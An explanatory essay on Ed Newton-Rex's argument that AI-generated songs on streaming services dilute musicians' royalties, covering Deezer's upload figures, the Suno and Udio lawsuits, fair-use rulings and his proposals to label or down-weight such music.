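# Ed Newton-Rex on AI-generated music on streaming services

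## Who is Ed Newton-Rex, and how did AI songs come to fill streaming services?

Ed Newton-Rex is a composer who used to build AI music systems. He founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies for how they obtain their training data. AI-generated songs now arrive in great numbers on streaming services such as Spotify, Deezer and Apple Music. To make a music generator, developers train a model on a very large number of existing recordings. The model learns patterns of melody, sound and voice, and can then produce new songs. Newton-Rex objects that these songs compete with the musicians whose recordings were used to train the model, and draw royalties away from them.

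### From Jukedeck to Fairly Trained

According to his biography at King's College London, Newton-Rex founded Jukedeck, one of the first start-ups to generate music with AI, in 2010. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, bought it in 2019, according to the editor's preface to Newton-Rex's *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*. He ran ByteDance's AI music lab, then led product for TikTok in Europe, and then ran the audio team at Stability AI, a company best known for its image generator. His team there built Stable Audio, a music generator that TIME magazine named one of the best inventions of 2023. He also composes, mostly choral music, which Boosey & Hawkes and Novello publish.

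Newton-Rex left Stability AI in November 2023, according to The Next Web's *VP of UK's top generative AI firm resigns over 'fair use' controversy* (2023). The US Copyright Office had asked for comments on generative AI, and Stability had answered with a 23-page submission that called training AI models on copyrighted works fair use. Fair use is the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission or payment. Whether it applies depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the original work. Newton-Rex objected on that basis, saying he could not see how the exception covered the training when people can plainly use these generators to make works that compete with the ones the models were trained on.

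He also argued that even if the courts disagreed with him about the statute, it was wrong for companies worth billions to train models on creators' work without asking, because creators live off copyright and the models might replace them. He did not turn against the technology, which he had worked on for 13 years by then. Stable Audio was trained on licensed music, and the rights holders got a share of the revenue, so he was asking other companies to do what his own team had already done.

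People then asked him which companies trained on licensed work, and a certificate seemed the quickest way to answer them, he told Scientific American in *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. He founded Fairly Trained in 2024. At launch, Fairly Trained said it had certified nine companies in image, music and singing-voice generation, and that it refuses to certify any model that relies on fair use.

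Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires every piece of training data to be under a contract with someone entitled to supply it, under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The same rule covers any outside model that the developer builds on and any model that produces synthetic training data. Applicants must also check their suppliers' rights and keep records of each model's training data. Fairly Trained reviews the certificate every year and charges an annual fee of $500 to $6,000, depending on the company's revenue.

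A licence from a record company counts as consent under these rules, so the musicians on a recording need not have agreed individually. The certificate also does not limit how many songs a generator produces. In late 2025 the Fairly Trained list had thirteen names, most of them in music. One was Boomy, whose users had made more than 18 million songs that they could publish and earn money from. Those songs compete with other music for listeners whatever the model was trained on, so the certificate addresses Newton-Rex's complaint about consent but does not reduce that competition.

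Neither Suno nor Udio, two of the most prolific song generators, was on the list. Much of the argument about streaming is about the music people make with them.

### From a text prompt to a streaming service

Suno opened to the public in December 2023. A user types a description of a song, such as its style, mood and subject, and gets a finished recording with instruments and sung vocals. Udio does much the same. Fortune (2026) noted that musical novices can use such tools to make professional-sounding songs in seconds. Louder's *There's a band with more than half a million monthly listeners* gave Suno's price in mid-2025 as $8 a month for up to 500 songs, which is less than two cents each.

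The major record companies sued both firms in 2024, alleging that they had trained their models on stolen works. Warner Music settled with both the following year. By September 2026, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, was telling staff that its artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). This makes it harder to call Suno an unlicensed model, meaning one trained on copyrighted recordings without the owners' permission. The description may still apply, since Warner can license only its own catalogue and Suno does not disclose what it trains on.

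To get a song onto Spotify, its maker first downloads it. Suno's paid subscribers may download and sell their songs, according to the music site Neon Music. The maker then sends the file, with a title, an artist name and a cover image, to a distributor, which delivers recordings to many streaming services at once and passes the royalties back. Human musicians without a record company use the same route. When Agence France-Presse asked about AI music in July 2025, a Spotify spokeswoman referred to this arrangement, saying that all tracks are "created, owned, and uploaded by licensed third parties" (ABS-CBN, *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band admits*, 2025).

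Very little along this route would stop an ordinary AI song. Spotify does not ban such music, and by Neon Music's account its filter looks for mass uploads and fraudulent plays. Someone who uploads one album under an invented band name is doing neither. Listeners are not much of a check either. In a blind test that the polling firm Ipsos ran for Deezer (2025), with two AI songs and one human one, 97% of people could not tell which was which. (The figure is oddly high. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, so either the songs actively misled people or many of them declined to guess.)

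Software detects AI music far better than people do. Deezer's tool searches the audio for faint artefacts each generator leaves. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer still accepts most AI tracks, but it labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. In July 2026 it said it would start deleting those that fraudsters use or that nobody has played for six months.

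### How a stream turns into money

Most streaming services set aside a share of their revenue, called the royalty pool, and divide it according to each recording's share of all streams, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Spotify, Apple Music and several others use this system, known as pro-rata payment, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

A subscriber's money therefore goes into the common pool, which is divided according to everybody's plays, rather than straight to the musicians that subscriber listens to. Subscription income does not rise just because people upload or play more songs, so each additional play slightly lowers the value of every other play. Newton-Rex bases his claim that AI songs dilute musicians' royalties on this fact.

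Cheap generation also helps fraudsters. In the usual scheme, according to The Next Web (2026), someone generates thousands of songs, uploads them in bulk and pays for bots to play them. Having so many songs lets the fraudster spread the fake plays thinly, so no single track needs to become suspiciously popular. One American pleaded guilty to a version of the scheme worth $8 million. The industry calls such plays artificial streaming, and they are a good part of why so many of these songs exist.

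### Deezer's count

The best running count of AI uploads comes from Deezer, a French service much smaller than Spotify. Deezer has run its detection tool on incoming music since January 2025. Agence France-Presse reported the earliest figures in the story that ABS-CBN carried. Deezer published later figures in press releases, including *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* gives the January 2026 figure. Wendel (2026) gave the latest figure, from October 2026, on Deezer's behalf in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

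| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of daily deliveries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | about 10% | ABS-CBN |
| April 2025 | over 20,000 | 18% | ABS-CBN |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | Deezer |
| November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% | Deezer |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | Music Business Worldwide |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | Deezer |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at peak | Deezer |
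| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | Wendel |

Dividing the daily number of AI tracks by their share of deliveries gives a rough daily total for each date. Subtracting the AI tracks leaves about 91,000 other tracks a day in April 2025 and about 95,000 a year later. Musicians were uploading roughly as much as before, and nearly all the growth in deliveries came from AI generators.

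In the last two rows, "over 50%" describes the busiest days, so it is not quite comparable with the 44% for April. The October release repeats the wording of the July one almost exactly. Deezer may have reused the June measurement, so I would not conclude that the share had levelled off. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the size of the problem, because it has sold its detection tool to other companies since January 2026.

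All of these figures count uploads to one service, Deezer, and do not measure listening. Wendel puts fully AI-generated tracks at between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, far below their share of uploads. The figures also leave out songs that people made with some help from AI. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives a figure for July 2026 that covers any music that "used AI". That share is smaller than Deezer's despite the wider definition, so the two counts must differ in method or in the music they cover.

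### The Velvet Sundown

Most AI uploads find hardly any listeners, but The Velvet Sundown attracted a great many before anyone behind it had said it was an AI project. The supposed band released an album of 1970s-style folk rock, *Floating On Echoes*, on 5 June 2025 and another, *Dust And Silence*, on 20 June, according to the timeline in The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025). Its Spotify page named four members who did not exist, including a "vocalist and mellotron sorcerer" called Gabe Farrow.

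Within about two weeks the act had more than half a million monthly listeners on Spotify, and it soon had a million. Few of them had probably searched for it. The songs appeared in Discover Weekly, the playlist that Spotify compiles automatically for each user, and on third-party playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers, as GBH (2025) reported. Some of the streams may also have been fake. The Fader pointed out that Spotify has long had trouble with fake streams, though nobody has shown that this act bought any.

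Reddit users grew suspicious when they could find almost no trace of the band elsewhere. Deezer was already showing a notice that AI might have created some of the tracks. The band denied this through its official channels, according to PRS for Music, the British society that collects royalties for songwriters. Then a man calling himself Andrew Frelon, posing as the band's spokesman, told Rolling Stone that it had used Suno. He had no connection with the band and admitted the next day that he had hoaxed journalists. The band's real account later described it as "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", on 5 July according to The Fader, or 3 July according to *The Velvet Sundown* from Berklee, the American music college. The band still released a third album on 14 July, and Berklee put its monthly audience at over 1.4 million.

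Around this time, Newton-Rex told BBC News that such music was "theft dressed up as competition", according to PRS for Music. He said AI companies take artists' work to build their products and then flood the market with imitations. His charge concerns how the generator was trained, and there is little evidence on that for this band. Only the hoaxer named its generator outright, although Louder thought the recordings sounded like Suno.

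Other acts have done better since. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by the wholly artificial act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country song downloads, as DW reported. AI songs probably reach listeners much more often without becoming hits. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists they brought, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had none. These are different groups of people, and a single track was enough to count. But if the 57% figure also applied to the people surveyed, only 43% of them would have playlists free of such tracks, so at least 31% of all those surveyed, and possibly many more, would be wrong in thinking that theirs had none.

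## Why does he say AI songs cost musicians money, and do the figures bear him out?

Newton-Rex makes the argument most fully in *It's time for streaming services to act on AI music*, an op-ed that Music Business Worldwide published on 29 August 2024. He wrote that Suno and Udio trained their models on musicians' recordings without a licence. Streaming services distribute songs made with those models and pay royalties on them from the same pool as everyone else's. Musicians therefore earn less because of products built from their work against their wishes.

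Newton-Rex quoted an open letter from earlier that year, in which more than 200 artists warned that AI companies' efforts would "substantially dilute the royalty pools". He added that the dilution had already begun.

Newton-Rex's argument combines two independent claims, one about money and one about fairness. Pro-rata royalties don't depend on who made a track, so for the same number of streams, a song from a fully licensed generator dilutes other musicians' royalties as much as a song from an unlicensed generator or a new song by a human musician. The fairness claim depends on how the developer got its training data, and it would still hold if AI songs earned almost nothing.

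His later statements also divide between money and fairness. He was talking about money when he told Bloomberg Opinion, "We're seeing AI music shrink the royalty pool for human artists" (Laurent, 2025, *AI ‘cannibals’ eating into $20 billion music market*). Strictly, the pool stays the same size, but human musicians receive a smaller share of it. His remark to BBC News about "theft dressed up as competition" is mainly about fairness.

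### What Suno and Udio have admitted

In April 2024 Newton-Rex wrote about striking similarities between Suno's output and copyrighted songs, and he later did the same for Udio. He acknowledged at the time that the two firms might have signed unannounced licences, but the record companies' lawsuits ruled that out. Both firms replied, in identical words, that their training recordings "presumably included recordings whose rights are owned by" the major record companies. Suno also said it had used "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet.

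Suno has since given more detail, according to *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that summarises court filings. The company admits that it trained its models on millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with a downloading tool called YT-DLP. It denies that this was unlawful, arguing first that it was fair use because any copying happened in a back-end process that the public never sees and served to make a new product.

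Universal and Sony filed that second suit in September 2026. Their first, from June 2024, covers only 560 recordings. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno wants the second case paused until the judge rules on fair use in the first. Sony's case against Udio was still open in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

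*Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) explains that Suno has been able to train on licensed music since its settlement with Warner. But Universal and Sony allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train its newest models, v6, on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). So the first step of Newton-Rex's argument holds for the models he was writing about in 2024, but is still in dispute for v6.

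### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a royalty pool holds $1 million and listeners play human music 1 billion times. Each play earns a tenth of a cent, so a musician with 1 million plays gets $1,000. If AI tracks then add enough plays to make up a share *a* of the total, and her own plays stay the same, her payment falls to $1,000 × (1 − *a*).

Fraud changes the calculation because a service leaves out the fake plays it catches. If it excludes a fraction *f* of the AI plays, she gets $1,000 × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *af*). All the payments below are illustrative.

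| AI share of all plays | AI plays excluded as fraudulent | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $1,000 |
| 0.5% | none | $995 |
| 0.5% | 85% | $999.25 |
| 1% | 85% | $998.49 |
| 3% | 85% | $995.38 |
| 3% | none | $970 |
| 20% | none | $800 |

These calculations assume that the AI plays are additional listening. Her payments would be the same if AI tracks took plays evenly from all human musicians, because only her share of the total counts. She does much worse if her own listeners switch more than other people's. If AI tracks have 0.5% of all plays, none of them fraudulent, but have taken a tenth of hers, she gets about $896. General dilution costs her about $5, and the lost plays cost her nearly $100.

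Some musicians can therefore lose a lot even when the average loss is low. People who make background music for studying or sleeping are probably the most exposed, since their listeners often let a playlist run without choosing the tracks. Deezer's percentages cover all music together, so they cannot confirm this.

### How much people really listen to AI tracks

Deezer (2025) put fully AI-generated tracks at about 0.5% of its streams in June of that year, and said most of the AI tracks it received each day were never played. By October 2026 the share had risen to between 1% and 3%. Deezer first estimated that up to 70% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, and Wendel later put the figure at up to 85% for 2025. Deezer says it pays nothing for the fake plays it detects.

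Excluding fraud at those rates, real listening to AI songs was about 0.15% of all streams in June 2025 and between 0.15% and 0.45% in October 2026. The October 2026 estimate uses the 2025 fraud rate. Both fraud rates are "up to" figures, so real listening could be higher. Based on these estimates, the musician in the example loses less than $5 of her $1,000. She would lose at most $30 even if every AI play on Deezer were genuine.

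Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, however, so its figures are a poor guide to services that recommend them. AI tracks may well have a higher share on a service whose automatic playlists include acts like The Velvet Sundown. Newton-Rex is right that dilution is happening, but on Deezer, the one service with good figures, it is still small for the average musician.

Fraud supports Newton-Rex's claim about money only where the streaming service fails to catch it. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, pleaded guilty to an $8 million scheme that shows how much fraud can go undetected. According to the 2024 federal indictment, Smith calculated in 2017 that his 1,040 bot accounts could play about 661,000 songs a day, which would earn about $1.2 million a year at half a cent a play. From 2018 on, he obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs so that he could spread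 the plays thinly across them.

That money came out of royalty pools that other musicians would have shared. But listeners hadn't chosen Smith's songs over theirs, and he began years before Suno or Udio existed. His case is better evidence of weak fraud detection than of competition from models trained on musicians' recordings.

The alarming sums in this debate come from a forecast that CISAC, the international confederation of royalty-collecting societies, commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to the forecast, nearly 25% of music creators' revenues are at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion in that year. Laurent cites its estimate that AI music will take €10 billion over the whole period to 2028 by replacing artists' work. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast revenue from AI music will grow and how much of it will replace spending on human music. Nobody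 had measured either when the study came out, and CISAC's members collect royalties for the people who stand to lose.

If the whole forecast loss came from dilution on streaming services, AI tracks would need about a quarter of all paid plays. On Deezer they have less than 0.5%, if the 85% fraud rate still holds. With the same share of the $20 billion market that Laurent describes, they would earn roughly $30 million to $90 million a year. Creators also earn money outside streaming, for example from advertising, where a client can replace a composer with a generator. The forecast could therefore come true without AI tracks reaching a quarter of streams, but it isn't evidence of what dilution has cost musicians so far.

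### Objections

Newton-Rex argued in the op-ed that "royalties are being diluted now" and that services need not wait for the courts before they act, though someone could accept these figures and see no urgency. The trend supports him a little, since AI tracks' share of Deezer's streams at least doubled in sixteen months. But most of the increase may be fraud, which services already refuse to pay for when they find it.

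Catalogues were also overcrowded long before Suno. Human musicians upload tens of thousands of tracks a day, and every one that finds listeners reduces the others' share of royalties. Newton-Rex himself discussed an earlier kind of clutter, the white-noise recordings that people uploaded as a cheap way to collect royalties. Spotify expected its measures against such abuses to move about $1 billion to emerging and professional artists over five years. That is about $200 million a year from a single service, more than the rough estimate above for AI tracks across the whole market.

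He answered that AI music redirects royalties as white noise does, and is worse because developers make it from the work of the artists it competes with. The use of their work is a real difference, and it concerns fairness. The comparison with white noise is weaker, because although uploading thousands of songs for bots to play is gaming the system, uploading one AI song that people enjoy is not.

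Some people do enjoy AI songs. In *Competition from AI music, Country Girls Make Do*, Sag (2025) wrote that music insiders had told him the best ones can make a songwriter wish they had written them. He also cited a survey in which a third of Americans accepted instrumentals written by AI and over a quarter did not mind AI vocals. If listeners choose an AI song on its merits, the musician has lost that play to ordinary competition, and pro-rata payment is working as intended.

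This is a good reply to the claim about money alone, because no musician is entitled to a fixed share of plays. It does not address the claim about fairness, because a song can be excellent and still come from a model whose developer should have paid for its training data. Many listeners also probably do not know that AI music is in their playlists, so they have not chosen it in any strong sense.

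The best-known objection is that human musicians also learn from existing recordings and then compete with the people who made them. Newton-Rex asked readers not to raise it. "Training an AI model is nothing like human learning," he wrote, and its effects on the market are "also wildly different". His op-ed contains no argument for either claim.

The first is too strong as it stands. A songwriter and a model both pick up patterns from other people's songs, and copyright has never required songwriters to buy a licence for their influences. But it matters that a developer copies millions of files to build a commercial product, and that Suno took its files from YouTube, while a songwriter mostly listens.

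Newton-Rex's point about the market is much better. A musician may need years to learn a style and then write a few dozen songs a year in it, while a Suno subscriber can make hundreds in a month. But a licensed generator can produce songs just as quickly, so the difference in scale does not support his distinction between licensed and unlicensed models. To support it, he also needs the premise that developers owe musicians a choice about whether their recordings are used to train a model that can compete with them on this scale. Many people would accept that premise, but the comparison with human learning cannot establish it.

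### Market dilution in American law

American judges have disagreed about much the same question. To decide whether copying is fair use, they weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Market harm usually means that people buy the copy instead of the original. The theory of market dilution also counts harm from AI output that copies no particular work but competes with works of the same kind.

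The US Copyright Office endorsed the theory in a May 2025 report. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", but argued that the law covers any effect on the market. It wrote that the speed and scale of AI generation "pose a serious risk of diluting markets for works of the same kind", as quoted in PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate*. The Office released the report only in a pre-publication version, and courts do not have to follow it.

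Two federal judges in California took opposite sides the next month. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors had sued Meta for training its language models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria called the training highly transformative, which usually favours the defendant, but he thought market dilution would make such training illegal without permission in many circumstances. Meta still won because the authors had not presented enough evidence of dilution.

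Judge William Alsup rejected the theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another case about books. He compared training to a person reading the classics, memorising them and then writing in a blend of their styles, which he said nobody would call infringement. He wrote that copyright law does not aim "to protect authors against competition". Chhabria thought this a poor comparison because a person who learns to write cannot produce countless competing works with hardly any effort, which is close to Newton-Rex's point about the market.

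Opponents of the market dilution theory think it would stretch copyright far beyond its purpose. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, called the theory unsupported in *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*. Copyright protects particular works and leaves styles and genres free for anyone, so a new song that copies nothing is lawful competition. Smartphones flooded the market with photographs and made life harder for professional photographers, but nobody treats that as a copyright injury. The theory also has no obvious limit. Universal told the Copyright Office that AI songs in one genre might compete with human songs in any other. Some opponents also say the theory breaches the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech by penalising people for making new works that infringe nothing.

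A reasonable answer to the smartphone example is that camera makers did not copy professionals' photographs to build their cameras, whereas a court considers fair use only after somebody has copied protected works. The court then decides whether to excuse that copying, and it can consider the consequences without banning any style. The worry about limits is harder to answer, because nearly every generator competes with something in its training data.

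Music may be the best test of the dilution theory, because under pro-rata payment every paid play of an AI song takes a calculable amount from the same pool that pays other musicians. An AI novel, by contrast, might or might not take a sale from another novelist. The trade associations for American record companies and music publishers made this argument in a court brief of November 2025, writing that AI songs "dilute royalty pools by diverting payments to fictional bands", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). But the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost for lack of evidence, and Deezer's figures so far would support only a modest claim.

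The associations filed that brief in a case about legal research. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database to train a rival search engine. A federal appeals court ruled against Ross in September 2026, largely because Ross had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in the opinion for *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. The judges also stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted. The ruling helps the record companies where a developer copies works to build a direct rival, but it leaves open whether AI songs that don't copy any particular work can count as market harm.

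A German court has gone furthest on music. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German royalty-collecting society, which had sued Suno over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". Because the training took place in the United States, the judges applied American law to it and found that all four fair-use factors went against Suno, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). When GEMA entered the original lyrics, style and title, Suno returned recordings that closely resembled the originals, so the court could rely on ordinary substitution and did not need the market-dilution argument. The judgment is not final and does not bind American courts.

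An American ruling on music could come first from a case in which Universal and other publishers are suing Anthropic for training its chatbot, Claude, on song lyrics. The publishers argue that Claude can produce competing work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported that the judge heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling. Suno expects the record companies' first case against it to test the dilution theory. Both sides have until 22 June 2027 to file motions that could decide that case without a trial, so a ruling before the second half of 2027 is unlikely.

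## What does he want streaming services to do?

In his August 2024 op-ed, Newton-Rex asked streaming services to label AI music, and then to ban or down-weight songs made with unlicensed models. He did not want them to wait for the courts. A service could do all this itself, since it already decides which tracks to accept, which to recommend and how to divide the royalty pool.

### AI labels

Newton-Rex called labels "table stakes", the least a service should do, and pointed out that Instagram and TikTok already had them. He wanted services to require uploaders to declare AI music, and to check tracks after upload using third-party detection software to catch people who had not declared it. Fans could then choose what they listened to, and so what they supported.

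He acknowledged that services would have to decide how much AI use should require a label. He wrote that typing a prompt and distributing the result is very different from taking inspiration from a MIDI generator, a tool that suggests notes for a musician to play or edit. As a starting point, he suggested labelling any track made using generative AI at all.

The rule is simple, but the label would not tell listeners much. A songwriter who borrowed four bars from a MIDI generator would get the same label as someone who typed one sentence into Suno. Musicians also use AI for mixing and mastering, according to Spotify in BBC News' *Spotify working on AI music tools with major record labels*, and the Beatles used it to clean up John Lennon's voice on "Now and Then". Cleaning up a recording probably doesn't count as generating one, but a service would have to decide many such cases. The label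 would be more useful if it listed what the AI had done, such as the vocals or the lyrics.

Newton-Rex hoped that most uploaders would be honest. Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?* is more pessimistic, arguing that spammers have no reason to declare AI and that honest musicians have little reason to, because the label would probably bring a public backlash. Attaching a financial penalty to the label gives both groups another reason not to declare AI. Streaming services would then have to rely mostly on checks after upload.

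Those checks can miss AI that leaves no trace in the sound. Hypebot's guest column *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticises new labelling and chart rules for covering AI recordings but not AI-assisted writing. If a singer records a melody and lyrics that came from a generator, the audio contains no artefacts for detection software to find. Newton-Rex's rule would require a label for that song, but the service would have to rely on the singer's word.

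### Bans and down-weighting

Newton-Rex wanted streaming services to do more than label AI-generated music. He wanted them either to ban music from unlicensed models or to give it less weight in both royalty calculations and recommendations. Otherwise, he wrote, it goes "head to head with the music it is trained on".

He did not suggest a particular weight. In the earlier example, the pool is $1 million and a musician has 1 million of the 1 billion human plays. If AI songs add 250 million plays, they have 20% of the total and her payment falls from $1,000 to $800. Counting each AI play as half a play reduces the total from 1.25 billion to 1.125 billion, so she gets about $889. The table assumes that all the AI songs come from unlicensed models.

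| Weight of an AI play | What she gets | What an AI song with 1 million plays gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | $800 |
| ½ | $889 | $444 |
| ¼ | $941 | $235 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |

A ban would also bring her back to $1,000 if listeners to the AI songs either stopped listening or moved evenly to human musicians. On Deezer, even if AI tracks have 3% of plays and 85% of those are fraudulent, giving AI plays half weight would add only about $2.30 to her $995.

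Recommending AI-generated music less often could matter more, because it would reduce the number of plays. The Velvet Sundown reached many of its listeners through automatic playlists. Newton-Rex ended the op-ed by writing that services should refuse to recommend music from products that exploit musicians' work without a licence.

Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, objects to Spotify's later decision to stop recommending artificial acts. He argues that the decision turns a label meant to inform listeners into a penalty, and that it protects producers rather than listeners' taste. That description also fits Newton-Rex's proposal, since he wants to protect musicians. But Newton-Rex would base the penalty on how the developer obtained its training data, so an AI song from a licensed model could still be recommended.

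For the same reason, he opposed a ban on all AI music. He thought some uses of AI in making music were good for musicians when the developer had licensed its training data, though he didn't say which uses. He expected a streaming service that rejected all AI music to appear and do well, as Cara had among image-sharing sites, but he didn't recommend a full ban for most services. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has since banned music made entirely or mainly by AI, according to Music In Africa's *Streaming platforms introduce policies to manage AI-generated music*.

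### How would a service know which model made a song?

To apply the penalty, a service has to know which model made a song and what the developer trained it on. Developers generally don't have to disclose their training data, although Newton-Rex thinks they should. Suno and Udio had made their admissions in court, but other companies might be doing the same thing unnoticed. He therefore proposed that services investigate for themselves and act on the "balance of probabilities" (more likely than not), the usual standard in civil cases.

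In 2025, Laurent reported, he suggested that services could enforce this by using detection tools like Deezer's to remove songs made with AI tools whose makers don't respect musicians' rights. The detector would have to identify which generator made each song. A tool that can only tell AI music from human music is good enough for labeling songs, but removing every song it flagged would penalize licensed models as well as unlicensed ones.

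Deezer says its tool can identify music from major generators such as Suno and Udio, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. It has also made progress in detecting AI music from generators whose output it has not studied. Such detection is useful for labelling but not for Newton-Rex's penalty, because the service still wouldn't know whose model had made the music.

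Naming the company may not be enough either. Deezer's researchers found that generators leave peaks at particular frequencies, which Water & Music describe as a fingerprint of the model's architecture. Two models with the same architecture, or design, can have quite different training data. Suno released its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and said it had trained them from scratch on different data from the old models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). If the new models share much of the old design, a detector might not be able to tell the two apart. The upload date would help a little, since Suno retired the old models the day it released v6, but people can still upload songs they made earlier.

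Uploaders can also defeat detectors by resampling a track or shifting its pitch, which musicians also do for ordinary artistic reasons. Stim, the Swedish royalty-collecting society, thinks detection alone cannot settle the copyright problem and wants compulsory licensing and full disclosure of training data, according to SoundGuys' *Deezer opens its AI music detection tool*. Disclosure would make Newton-Rex's test easier to apply. A Fairly Trained certificate could serve as evidence in the meantime, although he did not propose this in the op-ed and his organisation would collect the fees.

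False accusations are a real problem. Deezer's published error rate for human music is below 1 in 10,000, but about 95,000 tracks a day reached the service from other sources in April 2026. The tool could therefore wrongly flag up to nine or ten of them a day, or about 3,500 a year. A wrong label would embarrass a musician, and half weight would also cut her pay from $889 to $444 in the example above. Distributors run detectors too, and Water & Music warns that an overly aggressive one can stop a legitimate artist from releasing music at all.

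A service that applies the balance of probabilities carelessly makes this worse. Suppose the service is 60% sure that a song came from a certain model and 60% sure that the developer trained the model on unlicensed music. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is only 36%. Newton-Rex applied his standard to the model, where it seems reasonable because the developer can show its licences. A musician can't easily prove that she wrote a song herself, so a service should want much stronger evidence about the song. It should also offer an appeal, which he did not discuss.

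Songs made partly with AI are also difficult here. Read literally, his rule would ban a band's song because one backing vocal came from Suno. In July 2026 the three major record companies proposed a test for music charts that resembles his rule, though the resemblance is an inference from comparing the two. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) reported that a song would need to be mainly human-made, use only licensed AI tools and be free of streaming fraud. The companies ask for more than he does, since he would accept a fully AI-generated track from a licensed model, but their test would also exclude the band's song. Down-weighting could be gentler if a service adjusted the weight to the amount of AI in the song, though that amount would be hard to measure.

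### White noise and the courts

Newton-Rex cited two precedents for acting without a court ruling, Spotify's measures to cut royalties from artificial streaming and from white noise. Both show that a service can change who gets paid because it thinks the existing result is unfair.

They do less to show that his particular rule would be fair. A service can identify white noise by listening to it, and the person who uploads it to collect royalties is the one gaming the system. Someone who uploads a Suno song may have paid for a subscription in good faith, and any wrong in the training was Suno's. A closer comparison might be a song with an uncleared sample, a piece of someone else's recording used without permission. Services take these songs down even when the musician bought the backing track innocently. However, the copied recording is audible in these songs, unlike in most AI songs.

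A service that waits for the courts will have paid full royalties on songs made with Suno's earlier models for as long as anyone could use those models. An American ruling on them is unlikely before the second half of 2027, well after Suno retired them. The Munich court's ruling against Suno came nearly two years after the op-ed and is not final. But if Suno wins in the United States, a service that acted early will have withheld money from people who used a tool that is lawful there. It could reduce that risk by holding the money in reserve until the ruling. Newton-Rex would probably still support the penalty after a Suno victory, since he has argued that unlicensed training is wrong whatever the courts decide.

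### What a licence changes

Licensing can give musicians a say in how developers use their recordings and earn them money, but it doesn't change how the royalty pool is divided. If half the AI plays in the example came from licensed models, banning songs from unlicensed models would raise the musician's payment from $800 to only $889. If everyone who used an unlicensed model then moved to a licensed one and the AI songs kept their audience, her payment would fall back to $800.

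Licence fees might make up for this. Axios put Suno's paying subscribers at more than 2 million. At the $8 a month Suno charged in mid-2025, they would bring in about $190 million a year. AI tracks might earn $30 million to $90 million a year from streaming if Deezer's percentages held everywhere. Musicians as a group could therefore gain more than they lose if Suno passed on half its subscription income, but Suno has not disclosed the terms. The money goes only to those whose music is licensed. Suno says v6 uses no data from Universal or Sony, so a Sony musician would presumably get nothing from it, yet v6 songs would compete with hers for the same royalty pool, and nobody else can consent to that loss for her.

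Universal's settlement with Udio in October 2025 avoids the problem by keeping Udio's songs off streaming services. Udio agreed to confine new songs to its own platform, an arrangement known as a walled garden, and stopped downloads except during a 48-hour window it opened after the announcement. Newsday reported that users complained bitterly and that one accused Universal of taking away "our democratic download freedoms".

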